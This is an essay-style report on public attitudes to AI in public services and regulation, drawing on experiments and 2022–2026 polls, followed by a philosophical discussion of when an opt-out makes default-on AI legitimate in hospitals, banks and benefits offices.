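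Four to seven days after the task, the workers received an invitation to a final survey from what looked like a different employer. The survey repeated the questions about AI in public decisions. Of the 2,375 people Margalit and Raviv had invited to take part, 1,502 completed it.

When asked at the end, 73 percent of workers with the algorithm correctly said that it had assigned their task, while only 10 percent of those with a human boss thought an algorithm had done so. One worker complained that "an algorithm doesn't know me personally". Workers with the algorithm were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the task. They also seemed to classify the comments less accurately, but the evidence for that difference was weaker.

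Participants' views on AI in public decisions did not change, even straight after the task, and it made no difference whether the algorithm had given them the better-paid task or the worse one. Margalit and Raviv combined the answers on public decisions into a single score and estimated that the algorithm changed it by 0.001 to 0.010. The margins of error rule out a change much bigger than 0.03 in either direction. Reading the positive comments about AI for a few minutes moved the same score by 0.043 to 0.045, compared with reading about fashion, so it probably changed people's views more than having an algorithm decide their pay did.

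Workers who read the positive comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, while those who read the negative ones were 8 points less likely. Opinions on using AI for food stamps and homeless shelters also shifted. Opinions on using it for parole and restraining orders, which workers had liked least at the start, hardly changed.

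Even workers who had been sceptical of AI became more favourable after reading about its benefits, and those who had been favourable became less so after reading about its risks. The most persuasive positive points were AI's accuracy, mentioned by 26 percent of the workers who read the positive comments, and its potential to make workplaces safer, mentioned by 21 percent. The most persuasive negative point was racial discrimination.

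### How close the experiment comes to imposed AI

Ordinary surveys can't show how imposed AI changes opinion, because people who have encountered it may already differ from people who haven't. Someone who applies for many jobs online will encounter more hiring software than someone with a secure job, and may also have different politics. Margalit and Raviv avoided this problem by assigning bosses at random. Their comparison group also took orders from a boss they hadn't picked, so the experiment isolates the effect of the boss being an algorithm. The workers also had money at stake, since the better task paid $2 more than the worse one.

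The stakes were still far lower than in an essential service. The algorithm made one decision about an eight-minute task, and a worker who resented it could close the page and lose $1. A benefit claimant can't do that, and may have to deal with the same system every month. The experiment also took place just after ChatGPT's release, when only 15 percent of participants were familiar with it.

A bigger difficulty is that the experiment measured support for using AI, not for regulating it. A worker could finish it with the same opinion of algorithms in food-stamp offices but newly convinced that employers should have to offer a human boss. The first expectation, that imposed AI increases demand for rules, could therefore still be right.

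The null result may also be specific to the decisions in the survey. Margalit and Raviv suggest that a bad experience with software that judges job suitability might change people's views of government hiring software but not of software used for, say, police patrols. The survey's public decisions included nothing like hiring. They also suggest that people may not connect their own encounter with an algorithm to public policy, or may judge the policy by its effects on society instead of on themselves.

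Data opt-outs in England surged in 2021 after a publicity campaign, rather than after any change in patients' own dealings with the NHS. This fits the idea that people need someone to make the connection for them.

### Swiss opinion before and after ChatGPT

In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked two groups of people in Switzerland the same questions, one before and one after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022, and 1,488 others in July and August 2023.

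Participants considered seven decisions, including whether to grant a loan, how to diagnose a patient, whom to invite to a job interview and whether to release a prisoner. For each, they said how acceptable it would be for AI to decide, and how humans and AI should share the work. The table gives averages across all seven.

| Answer | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI deciding is not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
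| AI deciding is definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Only a human should decide | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Humans and AI should both be involved | 72.1% | 66.7% |
| AI can decide alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |

Opposition strengthened, but two-thirds of the answers in 2023 still favoured some combination of humans and AI. Most of the decline in that share came from people who had previously been happy for AI to decide as long as a human checked. The average answers on loans and insurance premiums both moved towards more human control.

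Baumann and colleagues did not ask participants whether AI had ever made a decision about them or whether they could have refused it. Their results therefore don't show that imposed AI provokes resistance, although they appear to support that view. They say that their study doesn't identify causes. Because they questioned different people each time, they also couldn't check whether the people who changed their minds were those who had encountered more AI in the meantime.

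Swiss news coverage of AI also grew over those 17 months, and the researchers suspect that stories about chatbots' errors and biases made people more sceptical. By the second survey, 96 percent of participants had heard of ChatGPT and 45 percent had tried it, so the term "artificial intelligence" may have come to mean something different to them. Both surveys defined it the same way, with examples such as Alexa and self-driving cars, but people who had read about ChatGPT that spring may have had it in mind anyway.

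It would have helped to ask participants whether a bank, employer or hospital had used AI on them without giving them a choice. If total opposition had risen from 24 to 30 percent both among those who said yes and among those who said no, imposition would be an unlikely cause. If it had risen only among those who said yes, imposition would be a more likely cause, although people who dislike AI may be quicker to notice when it is used on them.

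University graduates' acceptance stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. Women were more sceptical than men about AI in medical decisions, and that gap widened. Perhaps people with less power to avoid AI turned against it, or graduates had found ChatGPT more useful. The survey data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

American opinion shifted at about the same time. Every year since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked US adults how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022, then jumped to 52 percent in 2023. It has hardly moved since, and was 52 percent again in June 2026. This pattern fits neither expectation, because organisations kept adding AI to their services after 2023. Concern should have kept rising if imposition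 drove it, or fallen if people were getting used to it. The two effects could be cancelling out, but a sudden burst of news about AI is a simpler explanation for the jump.

### Who wants AI regulated

In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a German government phone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect related answers and each answer's probabilities depend on the answers that point to it. Software finds the arrows from the data, within limits the researchers set, such as that opinions about AI can't influence a person's age. The researchers can then fix one answer, such as how someone intends to vote, and see how the probabilities of the other answers change.

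Ninety percent of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI. The best predictor of this support was their opinion of the EU's planned AI law, which explained 32.9 percent of the variation. Voting intention accounted for 13.4 percent, and having recently seen or heard about AI in the media accounted for 12.3 percent. Age, education and income each accounted for less than 1 percent.

These are shares of a small amount of disagreement, since nine in ten people gave the same answer. Even among those who considered the EU law too strict, 73 percent wanted legal requirements, compared with 93 percent of those who considered it not strict enough. The strongest predictor is also not very informative, because anyone who wants tough rules will tend to find existing proposals too weak. Only 23 percent had heard of the EU law before the interview, so many people were judging rules they knew little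 about.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked a similar question in more countries. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US, and asked whether AI requires regulation. The average answer was 5.28 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). National averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

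Support was higher among people who saw AI as a risk, knew more about it, were older, or had more education or income. Occupation, left-right ideology, trust in technology companies and trust in government made no significant difference. The finding on ideology seems to conflict with the German one on voting intention. In Germany, support was 94 percent among left-wing voters, 88 percent among right-wing voters and 84 percent in a mixed group that included non-voters. Because the mixed group had the lowest support, part of what looks like a political difference may be a lack of interest in politics.

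Lundgren and Tallberg also showed participants pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and asked which they preferred. Proposals to protect people's safety were about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than proposals to promote innovation. This preference was stronger among people who expected AI to affect them badly. That finding is the study's closest evidence on imposed AI, but it is based on people's expectations, and someone may expect harm from AI without ever having had to accept it.

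The two surveys cast doubt on the idea that demand for AI rules fades as people learn more about AI. Better-informed people in the seven countries wanted more regulation. In Germany, 92 percent of people who had recently come across AI in the media wanted legal requirements, compared with 82 percent of others. Both are correlations, and people who already worry about AI may read more about it. But they are consistent with Margalit and Raviv's finding that information matters.

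Lundgren and Tallberg expect people's preferences to change as they encounter AI's effects in practice, much as opinions on nuclear power have responded to prominent events. But most people whose views changed after a reactor accident lived far from the reactor, so the comparison fits learning from the news better than learning from personal experience.

### Use, rules and regulators in American polls

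Americans are using AI more, even as their opinion of it worsens. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February, in which 49 percent used chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, though the wording of the question had changed. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16 percent expected a positive one. Adults under 30 were among the keenest users but also the most pessimistic, with 48 percent expecting a negative effect.

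Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes a similar change. The share of adults who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 70 percent in 2026. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, which could have suggested that people were getting used to it, but rose to 39 percent in 2026.

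In February, 63 percent of Pew's respondents said AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of AP-NORC's respondents said in September that it was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. The two totals are hard to compare because 16 percent of Pew's respondents weren't sure, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Among Pew's respondents with an opinion, 75 percent thought AI was moving too quickly. The polls therefore can't show whether opinion changed between February and September.

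Support for AI regulation extends beyond people who dislike AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that in early 2026, 65 percent of adult citizens said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8 percent said it had done too much. The share who said too little was 83 percent among people who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country and 43 percent among those who expected a very positive one.

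In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), 74 percent of respondents said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 percent in April 2025. This is higher than Annenberg's figure at least partly because Annenberg let people say that the government had done "about the right amount", while Quinnipiac asked only whether it was doing enough. Quinnipiac also found that 80 percent would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program directly supervised them and assigned their tasks and schedules. The workers in Margalit and Raviv's study did take a task from an algorithm, but only for a few minutes.

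Demand for rules stayed high in the autumn. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In an AP-NORC poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation.

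In Pew's survey, 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, while 65 percent in Annenberg's wanted more regulation. Those shares add up to 132 percent, so if both samples describe the same public, at least 32 percent of Americans want more regulation from a government they don't expect to do it well.

| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 2026 |
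|---|---|---|
| Republicans and people who lean Republican | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats and people who lean Democratic | 54% | 74% |
| All adults | 62% | 67% |

The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, which probably explains most of the reversal. Confidence in the regulator can therefore rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with AI. Demand for rules depends less on party, since majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too little. Yet Labow reports that only 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21 percent the Republicans, while 39 percent trusted neither.

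Americans also disagree about who should regulate AI. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters wanted AI developed carefully, but 28 percent thought the technology industry should oversee it, 26 percent chose state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. The industry came first only because support for government was split among three options, which together drew 61 percent. That total fits Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that Americans prefer government rules to rules from technology firms.

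## When an opt-out makes a default legitimate

A law that made organisations offer an opt-out from AI would probably be popular, because many Americans want more regulation. Public acceptance would make the arrangement legitimate in the empirical sense. Whether a hospital or benefits office is entitled to use AI on everyone who says nothing is a normative question. Philosophers, lawyers and economists were arguing about such defaults years before the first AI scribes.

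### The freedom to leave

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), the best-known defence of defaults, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler imagine a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever food comes first in the line. The director has to put something first. She could pick the order that leaves customers best off, a random order, the order that makes them as obese as possible, or the order that gives them what they would have chosen anyway. The last may be impossible, though it sounds the most respectful, because if choices depend on the order, customers may have no earlier preference to follow. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she should try to make customers better off and leave them free to take something else.

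Their defence depends on people being able to "easily avoid" whatever the planner has preset, and they treat ease of avoidance as a matter of degree. A seat-belt law with a heavy fine all but removes the choice, but as the expected fine falls towards zero, the law comes to resemble a default. On the same scale, a patient who can decline an AI scribe in one sentence has a nearly free choice, while a claimant who would miss the rent while waiting for an official is close to living under a mandate. In *Libertarian Paternalism and the “Yeah, Whatever” Heuristic*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Sunstein described many of the pair's proposals as "one-click paternalism", but few AI opt-outs in essential services work with one click.

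The cafeteria director is also trying to help her customers, unlike many organisations that preset AI. A bank that presets a chatbot to save on wages can't justify its default that way. Sunstein and Thaler extend their argument to defaults that help other people, such as presumed consent to organ donation. A hospital could likewise argue that its AI shortens the queue for everyone, but it would need evidence that patients get the time saved.

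Sunstein and Thaler suggest three ways to pick a default when nobody can directly measure what is good for people. The planner can follow what most people would choose if asked, make everybody choose, or pick the default that the fewest people leave. If 10 percent of drivers opt out of organ donation under one rule and 30 percent opt in under the other, Sunstein and Thaler see reason to prefer the first rule because fewer people change it. Applied to AI, this third method would reward an office for hiding the opt-out form. Following what most people would choose is safer. AI scribes would narrowly pass that test among the NYU Langone patients given the detailed description, though many of those patients would object.

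### Steering people who aren't paying attention

In a 2010 reply to Sunstein and Thaler, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch separate freedom (the alternatives a person can choose) from autonomy (the person's control over their own evaluation of those alternatives). Collins (2018), *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes the essay at length. A default leaves the alternatives in place, but if it works because people don't notice it or don't get round to changing it, the outcome reflects the designer's judgement more than their own.

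Hausman and Welch imagine a government that flashes "Brush your teeh!" on television too briefly for viewers to notice. If this worked, it would take away no one's options, yet they think it could threaten liberty, broadly understood, more than fining drivers who don't wear seat belts. A driver who grudgingly buckles up knows about the rule and has decided to obey it, while the viewer hasn't decided anything. Hausman and Welch call shaping choices in this way "alarmingly intrusive", even when it is for people's own good.

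They allow for shaping that nobody can avoid, and they don't object to methods such as cooling-off periods and active choice, which counter people's mistakes without pushing them towards one answer. These exceptions matter for AI because only some organisations can avoid setting a default. A clinician about to press "record" is already talking to the patient and can ask. A phone line has to answer with something, although its first sentence could offer to connect callers to a person.

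Sunstein (2015) defends his position in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, arguing that people keep their agency because nudges preserve freedom of choice and because people always choose within some arrangement of the options. This answers the charge that defaults take away choices, but it is a weaker answer to Hausman and Welch, who accept that the choices remain and object to how the designer exploits inattention.

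Hausman (2022) has since taken a more favourable view of some defaults. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, he points out that people often form their preferences on the spot, so a default need not override a settled wish. He defends defaults that follow a rule of thumb about what is good for most people, such as automatic enrolment in a pension, since saving for retirement usually helps and people can easily leave. Such a rule is much harder to find for AI in general. It could be that getting benefits sooner is good for people, but present evidence does not support a similar rule about having software record therapy sessions.

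### What people give up by refusing

On Wertheimer's account, a threat is coercive only if it would leave a person worse off than they are entitled to be and they have no reasonable choice but to give in (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Coercion"). A clinic that wrongly charged patients $2 for handwritten notes would be making a threat, but few people would call it coercion. If it wrongly made patients who declined the AI wait three months for a scan, many would have no reasonable choice but to accept it. This matters because coerced consent to a medical procedure is invalid, as Kiener notes in *Coercion*.

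Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat has to be judged against what people are owed, not what usually happens. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This would be an offer if daily beatings were the right baseline, but it is a threat because no one ought to treat a human being that way. The same ambiguity could arise with AI without any cruelty. Suppose an agency lets its human service decline until claimants expect to wait six weeks for an official, then proposes a decision within a day for those who accept AI. That is a generous offer compared with last month's service, but if claimants were entitled to a decision within two weeks all along, the agency is threatening to withhold something it owes them.

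Nozick also held that coercion occurs only when the person gives in. On that view, the specialist who cancelled the appointment for Kobi Leins's child because Leins refused did not coerce her. A clinic could therefore penalise everyone who opts out without coercing any of them.

The philosopher Joseph Raz argues that autonomy requires an adequate range of options as well as freedom from threats. He describes a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive, who can choose only such things as when to eat or scratch his ear, and a woman alone on an island with a dangerous animal, whose many decisions are all about staying alive. Neither lives autonomously. A bank customer who can pick between a chatbot and a voice bot has a choice like the man's, even though the Dutch rail study suggests that such choices make customers feel better. A claimant who must accept an AI decision or go without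 money has a choice like the woman's.

Raz's test applies to the range of options in a person's life, so it doesn't require any particular clinic to offer a human note-taker if others nearby do. Who removes an option also matters. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* describes Raz's account of autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* as deeply relational, which may explain why a clinic that withdraws an appointment as a penalty wrongs the patient in a way that a flood at the clinic would not, though both leave the patient without a doctor.

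### The people who never act

Speed is the simplest argument for default-on AI. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) reports that Nevada planned to use AI to draft rulings on contested unemployment claims, with a human referee reviewing each recommendation, to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. Under an opt-in, quick rulings would go mostly to people who read official letters and return forms, while a default would also reach people who would never have asked. Inertia keeps people from signing up as well as from leaving, as Australia found before it made My Health Record the default.

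Refusals also take resources from others. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites the US judge Henry Friendly's remark that each extra procedural step uses up limited resources. Huq also describes how, in 2018, Flint, Michigan, dropped a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents and went back to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate. Some households that had never objected to the software presumably kept dangerous pipes for longer.

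The argument against default-on AI concerns the same quiet people, because refusing takes time, confidence and some idea of what the software does. People short of all three are likely to keep an AI that serves them badly. Huq expects wealth, knowledge or social class to predict who appeals to a human. He uses this as an objection to human review, but it applies equally to relying on opt-outs for protection. Levesque (2024) uses "analog privilege" for arrangements in which well-off people get human attention and everyone else gets automation, with examples from legal services and online content moderation. An opt-out that only confident people use could have the same result. It could also deprive the organisation of its most effective critics, because the people best able to complain about the AI would no longer be using it.

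Both sides are therefore arguing about how well the AI serves people who never make an active choice, and average results can hide harm to some of them. The UK's fraud model for benefit advances, for example, might help honest claimants on average but still slow payments to non-UK nationals, whom it flags more often. An organisation that justifies its default by its benefits should publish results for the groups least likely to opt out.

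### When the human desk fills up

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 contacts a day. AI handles each one unless the person refuses, and the office has enough staff to handle 50 refusals a day. If 3 percent refuse, staff can serve all 30 people. If 10 percent refuse, 100 people ask for an official each day, and the backlog grows by 50 a day. After 20 working days, 1,000 people are waiting, and someone who joins the queue then will wait 20 working days.

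| Refusal rate | Refusals a day | Daily growth in backlog | Backlog after 20 working days | Wait for a new refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 5% | 50 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 6% | 60 | 10 | 200 | 4 working days |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 1,000 | 20 working days |

The office can keep its promise of a human alternative when 3 percent of people opt out but not when 10 percent do, even though its policy is the same. It therefore has a motive to keep the notice vague, since a clearer one might push opt-outs past 5 percent.

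The queue can also hide how many people want to refuse. Suppose that once the wait reaches 20 days, half of the 100 people who would refuse each day give up and accept the AI. Fifty people now join the queue daily, 50 leave it, and the wait stays at 20 days. The office reports a refusal rate of 5 percent and a desk working at full capacity. The other 50 people each day go through a system they wanted to refuse, and they are probably the ones who couldn't wait for the money. Although nobody at the office threatened anyone, the opt-out has become a threat in Wertheimer's sense if claimants are entitled to a decision within 10 days.

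Refusal rates vary so much between real services that it would be hard to plan for them. At the rate reported for AI scribes at Kaiser Permanente, fewer than five people a day would ask for an official. If people refused as often as job applicants in the Philippines asked for a human interviewer, 220 a day would. Bad publicity can also change the rate quickly. An office that normally gets 30 refusals a day would get about 54 if refusals rose in the same proportion as England's data opt-outs did in June 2021.

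An office could estimate demand by asking everyone to choose between AI and a person for a week, then staff the desk for the number who choose a person. It could also train other employees to help when the wait passes a limit, such as three days, and serve the most urgent cases first. Sunstein and Thaler's discussion of variety suggests where to spend a limited budget. Hotels let guests choose between smoking and non-smoking rooms but not between hard and soft mattresses, because most guests can put up with an average mattress but not a smoky room. A benefits office might likewise keep officials available for disputed payments and let AI answer all questions about opening hours.

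### Do people have a claim to a human decision?

If people had a right to a human decision, the office would have to find the staff whatever the cost. Huq examines four possible grounds for such a right, mainly against governments, and rejects them all. He defines the right as having a person judge the case after a machine has classified someone, since people are always involved earlier, when they design and train the software.

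Of the reasons for offering an opt-out, accuracy is the easiest to reject. Huq argues that machines often make fewer mistakes than people on tasks both can do, and that people who override them tend to make the results worse. Studies found that probation officers' changes to risk scores reduced accuracy. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences increased sharply, almost doubling in some places.

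Another possible ground for a right to human review is people's interest in taking part and giving reasons. Huq tests it with the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious employee found the mistake. Huq argues that a right to human review would also attract people whose claims the software had correctly refused, and that reviewers can't reliably tell them from people like Taylor. If the law fixes which facts count, claimants may have nothing relevant to add. Correcting wrong data for everyone also does more good than correcting one case. Huq also doubts that a human decision is more dignified, since someone claiming welfare may prefer impersonal software to having a powerful stranger go through their failings.

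Another argument for a right to a human decision is that the state owes people reasons and individual treatment. Huq answers that officials often act without giving reasons, and that humans also generalise from groups. A final argument is that the right might check the growing power of governments and large companies. Huq sympathises with that worry but doubts that scattered individuals, each deciding whether to object, could do much about it. He tentatively proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and which would require sound training data and at least the normal standards of the industry.

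Some scholars agree with parts of this. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right in EU data law has failed on every count, including accuracy and dignity, but wants new legal mechanisms to support human agency. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade. Others think Huq's comparison is incomplete. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the argument that flawed human judgement justifies automation, because deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, want an individual right to contest decisions in addition to rules for whole systems.

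Huq's evidence on overrides is about people who correct a machine's answer, so it doesn't directly cover someone who refuses the machine from the start. His point about accuracy carries over, but how much it matters depends on who the mistakes harm. An official who wrongly releases a dangerous defendant or pays a false claim harms other people. But if a doctor types a worse note than the software would have written, most of the harm falls on the patient who opted out of the software, and that patient should usually be free to accept it.

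Nevada's plan could also encourage rubber-stamping. A referee who agreed with the AI would sign its draft ruling, while one who disagreed would have to revise it, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. A claimant who wanted a human decision would do better with a referee who had not seen the draft.

The main question is whether wanting to deal with a person gives someone a claim to one. Huq suspects that the demand is little more than an "aesthetic preference". But the US job seekers surveyed by Wang and colleagues seemed to value the option of a human evaluation for more than its accuracy. Shany (2023) finds that people who have won recognition for new human rights relied on moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Americans broadly support a right to refuse AI in major financial decisions, but their support doesn't establish the moral claim or the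 need. It is still a decent reason to offer the option of a person, without calling it a right, wherever doing so is cheap and harms nobody else.

### An honest mandate

If an office can't provide people to handle claims without AI, it might do better to make the AI compulsory and say so. One agency might use AI on every claim under a law that the legislature debated, publish error rates for different groups, and let claimants appeal. Another might let claimants opt out through a form on the ninth page of a notice, which one in 500 people completes. The second agency offers more choice on paper, but when its AI fails, it can tell the people harmed that they could have refused.

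Hausman and Welch's comparison of the seat-belt law with the hidden message favours the first agency, because people who know about a constraint can oppose it. In *Power to Nudge*, Schmidt describes a similar objection from critics of nudging, who argue that inconspicuous influence is harder to control democratically than taxes or mandates. Schmidt replies that governments can make nudges transparent and accountable too. If so, the second agency's fault is the hidden form, not its use of a default.

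A mandate is more legitimate than an unusable opt-out only if the people under it can hold someone responsible. Non-citizens who must submit to a face scan when they leave the United States can't vote there, so the usual defence of a mandate, that it is accountable, is weak in their case. It is also weak for private organisations, since a hospital's patients don't elect its board and a bank's customers can only leave. Even an accountable mandate does nothing for a minority with strong objections, such as patients who fear what could happen to a recording.

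### Conditions for a legitimate opt-out

Taken together, these arguments support six conditions, each of which some of the theorists would reject.

Before AI handles people's cases, an organisation should tell them that it will and that they can refuse. Sunstein and Thaler's freedom to leave doesn't help anyone who doesn't know about it. Hausman and Welch would call such notice too weak wherever the organisation could ask each person, since people may stay with an announced default out of inertia. Huq would probably rather spend the money on testing the software.

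Opting out should be quick and should leave nobody with less than they are owed. These conditions follow from Wertheimer's baseline and from Sunstein and Thaler's requirement of easy exit. Some planners would reject this standard, including a type Sunstein and Thaler describe who preserves choice but is sure enough of what is good for people to make opting out burdensome. The philosopher Michael Gorr would reject it as too lax because he measures threats against what a person wants rather than what they are entitled to.

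The human alternative should be able to serve everyone who would refuse the AI if they knew they could. Raz's demand for adequate options supports this where people can't go elsewhere, and the benefits office shows what happens when the alternative can't serve them all. Huq would object that the staff could do more good improving the system for everyone. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, doubts there is a plausible case for giving every member of society an adequate range of options.

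The default should benefit the people who never respond to it, or others whom the organisation names openly. Sunstein and Thaler support this, as does Hausman in his later work. Hausman and Welch's 2010 argument implies that a good result doesn't excuse bypassing someone's judgement. Strict anti-paternalists, whom Sunstein and Thaler argued against, would deny that a hospital or agency is fit to judge what benefits other people.

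Outsiders should test the AI, and anyone it harms should be able to contest the result with a person who has the power to change it. Kaminski and Urban want both. Huq accepts outside testing but rejects individual human review as a general remedy, and Adam-Prassl doubts that adding a human achieves much by itself.

An organisation that can't meet these conditions should stop using AI by default, or seek open legal authority for a mandate. Huq would have few objections to a mandate for accurate and fair software. Sunstein and Thaler would oppose one wherever refusing harms nobody else, because they presume in favour of choice and see the right to leave as protection against mistaken or badly motivated planners. They would instead want the second agency to move its opt-out form from page nine to page one.
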